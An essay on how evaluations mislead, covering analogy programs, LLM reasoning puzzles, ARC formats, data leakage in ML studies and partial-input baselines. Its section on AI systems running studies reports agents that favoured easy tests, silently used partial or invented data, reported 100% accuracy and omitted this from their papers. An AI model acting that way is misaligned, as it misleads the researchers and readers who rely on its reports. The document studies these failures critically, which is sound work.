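With two objects on each side, there are only two ways to pair them, so choosing the right pairing takes one bit of information. SME also had to choose which relations to match, and the temperature difference was a real distractor. But the atom's description already included a heavy nucleus with an electron going around it, which is most of Rutherford's model.

A second example from Falkenhainer and colleagues has more objects. Water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. Leaving out a few details about liquids and flat surfaces, the code is:

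```
WATER
CAUSE( GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)),
       FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) )
GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))

HEAT
GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
```

The water and heat descriptions each contain four objects, which can be paired in 24 ways, so specifying the right pairing takes about 4.6 bits. FLOW appears once in each description, and matching those two lines gives the whole pairing: beaker with coffee, vial with ice cube, water with heat, and pipe with bar. The coder therefore supplied all 4.6 bits by choosing the order of the objects in each line. If the coder had instead written WARMS(coffee, ice cube), which is equally natural, water and pipe would have no partners, and nothing in the heat description would favour the difference in pressure over the difference in diameter.

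*Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998), a defense of SME, gives a similar example. SME can't match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), but it can if the coder writes both as GREATER, with loudness in one and size in the other. The paper presents this as flexibility, because SME can link loudness to size without being told to. That's fair, but whoever wrote GREATER twice had already noticed that both facts compare amounts, which is most of the analogy.

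### The charge and the reply

In a 1992 critique quoted by Harkness, Chalmers and colleagues wrote that the representations in SME's published examples "were designed in just the right way for the analogy to be made." They thought that building the representations was the hard part and, as with BACON, that no separate module could do it, because what people notice about one situation depends on what they are comparing it with.

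Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves letter puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?" Copycat groups the letters while it looks for a match, so it can treat aabbcc as three pairs and answer aabbdd.

Forbus and colleagues agree that comparison changes what people see. They cite an experiment in which people compared an ambiguous drawing with one of two others. People said the drawing had three prongs when it was next to a three-pronged figure, and four when it was next to a four-pronged one. But Forbus and colleagues deny that this makes perceiving and matching inseparable. The heart and lungs also depend on each other, but physiologists have learned a lot by studying them separately.

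They hold that the two processes take turns, and they cite Falkenhainer's program PHINEAS as an example. PHINEAS had no theory of heat. Given a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, it used SME to match the behaviour to a stored case of liquid flow and drafted a theory of heat flow from the match. The draft needed a counterpart to the pipe, so PHINEAS searched its knowledge of physics and selected the contact between brick and water.

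In the rest of the reply, Forbus and colleagues make the same charge against Copycat. Its designers hand-coded a network, the Slipnet, that fixes in advance which concepts can stand in for one another and how easily. Copycat receives letters as symbols, so it can't detect that b is a flipped p. It also can't handle problems outside the alphabet. Forbus and colleagues ask whether, if abc becomes abd, "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". They argue that SME could pick Mars if given the order of the planets and of the letters, whereas Copycat would need someone to link the two orders beforehand. They add that a sample PHINEAS problem involved 88 relations, compared with 15 for one of Copycat's.

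Forbus and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether building descriptions can be separated from comparing them. PHINEAS is a working counterexample to the claim that this is impossible "even in principle", and Mitchell's own analysis of Copycat divides it into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them. They are also right about the Slipnet, but the help Copycat got from its designers doesn't show that SME got none.

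The evidence on hand-coding is mixed. Falkenhainer and colleagues kept the same matching rules across their simulation experiments, reused one vocabulary from story to story, and tested SME on descriptions generated by other programs. SME produced fewer spurious matches on one of these descriptions, a more complex version of the water and heat example, than on many handwritten versions. That is hard to explain if SME worked only because people tailored its inputs. Still, people had written the theories and vocabulary that those other programs used, and SME depends most on a shared vocabulary.

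Some of the dispute was about a claim that SME's developers say they never made. Chalmers and colleagues wrote that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between the atom and the solar system. Forbus and colleagues replied that discovering it would include thinking of the solar system in the first place, and that SME models only the matching. Coded descriptions are a fair input for that narrower claim.

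### Visual puzzles typed as digits

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, for a model that couldn't process images. A Raven's puzzle is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The solver must work out which features matter, such as shape or size, and how each one changes from cell to cell. In the text version, the Digit Matrices, digits replace the features. A row might read [3 5] [3 7] [3 9], where the left digit stays the same and the right digit rises by two. Each feature has its own place in the cell, so the solver doesn't have to separate them, as it would with shape and size in a picture.

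GPT-3 beat the average of 40 undergraduates on every type of problem, though the best student got everything right. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.9 times theirs when it had to produce the answer and 6.3 times when it chose from a list.

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs were "already parsed and disentangled". They argue that people make about as many errors on the digits as on the pictures, which suggests that the hard part, for people, is finding the rules. This is good evidence that the Digit Matrices test real reasoning, but weak evidence of how much the format helped GPT-3, because people pick out shapes with almost no effort and GPT-3 couldn't do it at all. The result supports the claim that GPT-3 could find rules among symbols it was given, but not that it could pass Raven's test.

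### Shuffled alphabets

GPT-3 also beat students on letter puzzles like Copycat's. Damian Hodel and Jevin West (2023), and then Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024), suspected that the model was relying on familiar material, so they shuffled the alphabet. In one such alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t n, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", so "b f z t" should become "b f z n". Both pairs found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on shuffled alphabets.

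Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to look up the letters' positions, its accuracy matched that of about 200 human participants. It did significantly worse without code. In addition, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

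Counting probably explains less of the improvement than the reply suggests. The researchers told plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, but let the version with code reason at length first. Either the code or the reasoning could have raised the score. Even so, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve puzzles in an alphabet it had never seen, and that a low score on altered material isn't proof of recitation.

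### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure humanlike fluid intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In nearly all ARC evaluations, the model receives the grids as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with each number standing for a colour, rather than as images. This format gives the model the size of the grid and the exact contents of each cell, although the model still has to group cells into objects.

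ConceptARC is a simpler set of puzzles in the same style, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4V, which could read images, did substantially worse on pictures of these puzzles than the text-only GPT-4 did on typed ones. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues repeated the comparison with reasoning models on 480 test grids. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% as text and 5.6% as pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People, who saw only pictures, solved 73%.

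When the models could run Python, o3's score on pictures rose to 29.2%. The models often used image-processing software to recover the grid, in effect turning the picture back into numbers.

The text format does not explain the whole gap. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in a picture, and they had to type their answers as numbers in both conditions, while people used a drawing tool. A model could therefore understand a picture and still fail to write out the answer. The models are also from 2025, so their picture scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

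### Right answers and right rules

To address this problem, Beger and colleagues also prompted each model for its rule, then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid, and it relied on an ordering of colours that exists only in the typed version. In another puzzle, where the answer is the middle colour, Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which gave the right answer.

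About 27% of o3's correct grids on typed puzzles came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is a bit rough because the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules and nobody has tested people on the typed version.

Combining the grid scores with the rule judgments gives the share of all puzzles for which each solver stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The models had Python in all of these runs:

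| Solver | Correct grid, text | Correct grid, picture | Intended rule, text | Intended rule, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 57% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 57% | 14% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested | at least 54% |

If the inference being tested is finding the intended rule, the last two columns better show how much the text format helped. It added 17 points for o3, much less than the 46-point gap in correct grids suggests, but 43 points for Claude. On puzzles given as text, o3 is 21 points ahead of Claude in correct grids, but the two found the intended rule equally often. The human figure is a minimum because the researchers had no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

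Whether an unintended rule is a mistake depends on the claim being tested. Gemini's sorting rule is evidence that a model can find some rule that fits the examples, but not that it can abstract as humans do.

Beger and colleagues also tested whether the digits were helping GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as ? or &, which should make no difference to the puzzle, and ran the model twice on each version. On the original ARC, its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

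*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, late 2026) had five models use each ARC rule in five ways: write it as a program, recognise examples of it, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models produced the correct grid for 63 to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21 to 58%. Some of that drop comes from requiring five passes, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each test would pass all five 59% of the time. A more telling result is that models often gave answers that contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it.

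Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new typed puzzles with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. A single correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has the rule. But a model that always had the right rule and got one grid in seven wrong would solve all ten only about a fifth of the time, so failing to solve all ten is also weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

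## Prediction studies whose features contained the outcome

Whoever picked BACON's columns could see the law while preparing the table. Researchers who train a model to predict disease or war are in much the same position, because they usually have the whole dataset, including the outcomes, from the start. To estimate how the model would do on new cases, they set some cases aside, train it on the rest, and score its predictions for the set-aside cases. The score is meant to measure how well the model predicts an unknown outcome from what someone could know beforehand. It does so only if the model has no other information about the outcomes of the set-aside cases.

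### Predicting a disease from random numbers

Suppose researchers have 50 patients, 25 of whom have a disease, and 5,000 measurements of each patient, all of them random numbers. The measurements cannot help predict the disease, so any method that uses them will misclassify about half of new patients.

The researchers pick the 100 measurements that correlate best with the disease across all 50 patients. Then they cross-validate by splitting the patients into, say, ten groups, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every group has been tested. Their model gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient in the training data. In simulations of this procedure, the estimated error averages about 3%, although the true error is 50%.

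With 50 patients, the correlation between a random measurement and the disease typically differs from zero by about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such measurements, the 100 with the strongest correlations will be at least 0.33 from zero by chance. Those 100 make patients with the disease look alike, including those in the test group, because the researchers used every patient's diagnosis to choose the measurements before setting the test group aside.

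The correct procedure is to repeat the selection in every round, using only the 45 patients in the training groups. The selected measurements then correlate with the outcome by chance only in those 45, so the estimated error returns to about 50%.

This leak inflates scores more when there are more features per case. With 5,000 patients, the cutoff for the top 2% of features would be a correlation of only 0.033, positive or negative, and the false pattern would be much weaker. Sharma's version of the leak raised AUC by about two points on average, and by more on a small dataset.

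Real studies often leak the outcome by selecting features before cross-validation. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes work by Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) on gene data with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 features. Cross-validation after feature selection put the error close to zero, but the error was 15 to 20 percent higher on samples held out from the start. In one dataset, they could get an estimated error of zero even after scrambling the labels. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found this kind of leak in all 15 studies that selected features.

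Statisticians disagree about selecting features without using the outcome, such as by keeping the 1,000 measurements that vary most. According to a leading textbook, this is safe to do before splitting the data. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that, though Sharma found that rescaling had almost no effect, which suggests the bias is often small.

### Eight kinds of leakage

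Kapoor and Narayanan list feature selection before splitting as one of eight kinds of leakage. Their survey draws on 22 papers in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. Together, those papers identified 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By May 2024 their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 such papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies. A single review in law accounts for 156 of those studies.

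The totals are a poor measure of how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found it. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their figure as a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Within individual reviews, the share of flawed studies ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. The count also depends on which papers qualify as affected. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a preprint of the same survey, counted all 62 papers in a radiology review, whereas the project page counts 16.

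The eight kinds fall into three groups:

| Group | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mixed | No test set | Researchers score a model on the cases it learned from |
| | Joint preprocessing | They generate extra cases from existing ones, then split the data |
| | Joint feature selection | They pick the best 100 measurements using all 50 patients |
| | Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
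| Illegitimate features | Stand-in for the outcome | Blood-pressure drugs "predict" hypertension |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Temporal leakage | A model learns from later years and predicts earlier ones |
| | Related cases | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | An autism study leaves out borderline cases |

Duplicates are the closest of these to contamination in language models, as when published solutions to coding tests end up in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work didn't class sampling bias as leakage, but they include it because it also produces misleading correlations and inflated scores. However, leaving out borderline cases makes the test easier than the real task without giving the model any information about the answers, so "unrepresentative test" seems a better name for it.

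### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted to know whether fixing the leaks would change a field's conclusions. They chose research on predicting civil wars from facts about a country, such as its GDP. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. Newer papers claimed far better predictions from complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

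Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed 124 papers to 12 that tested their predictions on separate data and shared their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed complex models were superior.

Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) were missing over 95% of the values in their test data, including every value for 70 of their 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the other columns, including the outcome. A country's estimated figure for agricultural exports therefore depended on whether it had a war. The export figures for war and peace overlap a great deal in the original data but separate completely among the values filled in for the training data. In the filled-in test data, the peaceful cases cluster in a narrow band.

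The leak helped the random forest more because it can learn that peace falls within a certain range of a variable's values, while logistic regression can only treat a higher value as raising or lowering the risk of war. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with an invented variable that was one standard deviation higher, on average, in cases of war. The best possible rule would classify 69% of these cases correctly. As they deleted more values and filled them in by the same method, the measured accuracy rose, although losing data should have lowered it.

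Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a filled-in dataset from the first paper, so their studies had the same problem. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake, which is the clearest case of features that contain the outcome. They predicted whether a country was at war, and their inputs included the number of civil wars in progress there, taken from other researchers' lists. Another input was the war's estimated duration, which was blank unless a war had begun.

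Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each error and ran the models again:

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

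Where a paper tested several models of one type, the table shows the best result. The advantage of complex models disappears in the first two rows and nearly disappears in the third. When Kapoor and Narayanan also trained Wang's models only on earlier years, logistic regression slightly outperformed the complex models.

The corrected models in the last row still score highly, but none beats a rule that predicts whatever happened the year before. Because wars tend to continue, that rule is right 97.5% of the time. It is a partial-input baseline, since it ignores everything about a country except last year's outcome. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen had compared their models with a much weaker rule that always predicts peace and is right 86.1% of the time.

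The models can't be ranked by their corrected scores either. Muchlinski and colleagues' test data contain only 19 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse testing on data that are 95% missing. For another paper, with 11 outbreaks, they calculated that a reported AUC of 0.85 could plausibly be anything from 0.66 to 0.95. So the evidence that complex models predict civil war better than simpler ones is no longer valid, though they may.

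Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues had overlooked the problem with the missing values, which remained in the code the team revised in response.

### Sepsis scores and signs of treatment

The study of hypertension that used blood-pressure drugs as inputs reported an AUC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found in an appendix that these drugs were five of the six most important variables. They couldn't say how much the drugs had raised the AUC, so they measured a similar leak in other data. A model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care scored 0.76 with mechanical ventilation as an input and 0.64 without it. Ventilation usually starts after a patient is admitted to intensive care.

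*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024), a larger study, measured what happens when a model's inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. It examined a widely used product from the company Epic that scores hospital patients every 20 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often act on a suspicion of sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria, and in 85% of the sepsis cases they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

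The researchers scored the same model on 77,582 hospital stays using three cut-off times, with later cut-offs including more information about the outcome. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted all predictions up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before any sign of treatment. By that point, the model had flagged only 20% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

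Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about each patient. Kamran and colleagues also used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days, so they could have many more chances to get a high score. That would lower the AUC and may be why it fell below 0.5.

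Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had published evidence that the model helped in clinical use. That evidence and the study's findings could both be right. An alert might help patients by prompting a slow team to act even if the doctors already suspected sepsis, but the score of 0.87 doesn't measure early warning.

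*Machine learning for risk stratification of hypertensive disorders of pregnancy*, a study of antenatal care in Tanzania, presents its model as a screening tool because blood pressure is both an input and part of the outcome. The paper states that the model's high scores therefore don't represent prediction of future disease. Other researchers are less careful. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found many studies whose inputs were the laboratory values that help define the disease.

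### When AI systems run the study

Some AI systems now choose the data, write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Language models may have memorised published datasets, so the researchers invented a task in which the system has to train a classifier to identify which sequences of coloured shapes satisfy a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

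One experiment used 20 versions of a task, from very easy to very hard, with random names. Each system chose four for its study. When the list left out previous best scores, 18.0% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest fifth, about what chance would give. When the list included those scores, which were higher for easier versions, the share was 47.1%. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, with or without the scores. The AI Scientist v2 may not have been choosing tests that would make its own method look good, since a high previous score is also harder to beat. But someone who read only the resulting paper would still see a high score from an easy test.

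To check for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hadn't seen those labels should then score no much higher than 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system trained on them in its 20 runs. However, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own in five runs, and it reported 100% accuracy in three of those. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The papers the systems wrote often didn't mention this. Luo and colleagues don't count it as leakage, though it would fit Kapoor and Narayanan's third group, because the score was measured on different data from the data the claim is about.

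Both systems also used test scores to decide which experiments to pursue and report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked by their results in training and validation (a preliminary check on separate data), and then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate appeared to score best. After the switch, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

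This repeats the random-number mistake with whole experiments instead of measurements. It inflates scores more when the test is small. If five methods are all guessing, the luckiest will score about 8 points too high on 50 test cases, but only about 0.6 points too high on the 10,000 cases in this study. The systems are from 2025, and newer models may follow instructions about data more closely. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix the selection problem, because the developers made test scores visible to the systems at that stage.

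### What checklists can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is the model info sheet, a 21-question form that researchers fill in and publish with their paper. They have to explain how they kept training and test data apart at every step, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the population their claim is about. The REFORMS checklist covers the study more broadly, including its design and how far the results generalise.

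Kapoor and Narayanan report that their sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that they already knew what the errors were. Muchlinski and colleagues might well have written, in good faith, that they had kept their test data separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reviewers can't verify a sheet without the code and data, that a wrong answer may give false reassurance, and that subtle leaks can go unnoticed in fields where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. REFORMS also relies on researchers to report on their own work.

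Automatic checks would help with some leaks, so Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues go too far when they say that no statistical method can point out leakage. If researchers scramble the outcomes and rerun everything, including the feature selection and the filling of gaps, a sound procedure should do no better than chance. Scrambling exposed the problem in the gene data, and would probably have done so for Muchlinski and colleagues. Finding the leak from the blood-pressure drugs takes someone who knows what the drugs are for, because scrambling also breaks their link with hypertension, and the score would fall to chance despite the leak.

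Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the code and full logs for research by AI systems. They had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, some of which they had planted. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it saw only the papers, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For leakage alone, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. But even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct, so people would still have to check each one.

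## Questions that can be answered without reading them

Researchers can compute a partial-input baseline for almost any test whose questions have several parts. The civil war rule that used only last year's outcome is one such baseline. The method became well known through a test in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Half of an inference pair

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model should not be able to work it out from either one alone.

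SNLI, the first large dataset of this kind, has 570,000 pairs. Its makers took the premises from photo captions and had online workers write three hypotheses for each caption, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses and labels, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

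The clues came from the workers' writing habits. For false statements, they often used a negation such as "nobody" or "no", or said that someone active was sleeping. For true statements, they made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a guitar to an instrument. For statements that might be true, they often added a cause or purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. The median length of neutral hypotheses was nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

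The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They showed workers a premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. Both "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five words most typical of entailment. The neutral example added a purpose by having puppies run to catch a stick.

Each of these pairs can be correct. The problem is a pattern across thousands of them, which someone checking one pair at a time would miss. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the pattern. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, apparently because the same pattern appears more consistently in GPT-4's hypotheses.

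### Options without a question

For a multiple-choice test, the equivalent check is to show a model the options and hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models and three benchmarks, and the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer in 11 of the 12 combinations. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense. People had written its right answers and a language model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answer was right. Memorization probably wasn't the main cause, because scores stayed close to the baseline when the researchers showed the question with four blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the letter could answer.

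Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, went further and trained a small language model to pick the right option without the question. They then tested it on items it hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Options-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10 | 10% | 41% |
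| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected HellaSwag) | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the options-only score rose from 14 to 31 points above chance, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. This was presumably because the machine-written options looked different from the right answers.

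People who label data can also leave a pattern. In some tests, a model must find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines rules that use only a step's position in the log. On one set of 34 failed attempts, such a rule could match up to 88% of the labels. Often no single step had made the task impossible. In those cases, the label nearly always marked the point at the end where the agent gave up.

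### X-ray questions without X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the images. Radiologists then compared 200 questions with their X-rays and found one mismatch, but a question that matches its X-ray can still be answerable without it. On 200 sampled cases, the best AI model scored 83.8% and the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3%, which Pal and colleagues describe as AI exceeding expert performance.

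Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions, with the X-rays removed. On the private test set, it outscored every image-reading model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

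This is very strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about how the other models got their scores, because they may not have had the small model's practice with GPT-4o's questions, and the residents hadn't either. The small model may also have learned some real medicine, such as which findings are common, but the test was meant to measure a different skill.

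Models without this special training also did well. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models, which kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. In a separate test without images, models often described the missing picture, with details such as a license plate number.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Test designers often use that kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some. The problem also varies a lot by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), adding the image raised accuracy by about 1 point in one domain and 77 points in another.

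### What share of the score is available without the question

Asadi and colleagues divide a model's score without images by its score with them. This ratio ignores lucky guesses. On a five-option test, a model that scores 60% with images and guesses blindly without them would get a ratio of one third, even if the text gave nothing away. Subtracting chance from both scores fixes this:

share = (partial score − chance) / (full score − chance)

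Suppose chance is 25%, the partial score is 55% and the full score is 85%. The share is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 30/60, or 0.5. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of 55 out of 100 means that it knows 40 answers and guesses 15 of the other 60 correctly. A score of 85 means that it knows 80 and guesses five of the other 20 correctly, so the share is 40/80, which is also 0.5.

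Real tests give similar figures. The SNLI scores below come from Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, and the others from Asadi and colleagues:

| Test | Model | Part removed | Chance | Partial | Full | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | Premise | 34.3% | 70% | 91% | 0.63 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 20% | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.57 |
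| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 20% | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.64 |

A share of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the model's answers came through the shortcut. In the worked example, the model might use clues in the options for 40 questions and reason through the other 40, or it might reason through all 80, including the 40 it could have got from the options. Its full score would be 85% either way.

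A model may answer some questions correctly without part of the input but incorrectly with it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that the difference between the two scores therefore equals the questions gained by including that part minus the questions lost. On a 100-question test, a 30-point difference could come from 30 questions gained and none lost, or from 45 gained and 15 lost.

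The share also rises when a model is bad at the full task. Writers for *Adversarial NLI* (2019) tried to produce hypotheses that would fool a model. For the second round, the paper reports 43.3% accuracy for a model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis, and 42.6% for one that saw only the hypothesis. With three labels, chance is about 33%, so the share is 0.93. The clues in the hypotheses were weak, but they accounted for nearly all of the model's small lead over chance because it could do almost nothing with the premise.

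### Whether a model takes the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues thought the leading inference models of 2018 relied heavily on the wording of hypotheses. They divided SNLI's test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests the wording helped, but a model that used exactly the same clues as the classifier would have scored zero on the hard pairs. The 72.7% score is therefore also good evidence that the model was using the premise.

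Srikanth and Rudinger tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They chose examples that a model could get right from superficial clues, then rewrote the premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she was walking the ox in a green field, and in the new one she was riding it through the Sahara. On these matched negatives, a model that ignored the premise would give its old answer, which is now wrong.

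RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. Its accuracy was highest, at 90%, when a contradiction became an entailment, and lowest, at 42%, when a neutral pair became an entailment. So it mostly used the premise, but the old clues seem to have caused some of its errors.

Whether models use the available clues also depends on the dataset. Models given only part of each question had done well on both SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and MultiNLI. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested models trained on the full questions by replacing one part of each question with the same part of another, chosen at random, and counting how often the model changed its answer. The models did so at least 97.6% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, but only 47 to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. The check is fairly lenient because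 a model can pass it by noticing that two texts have no words in common.

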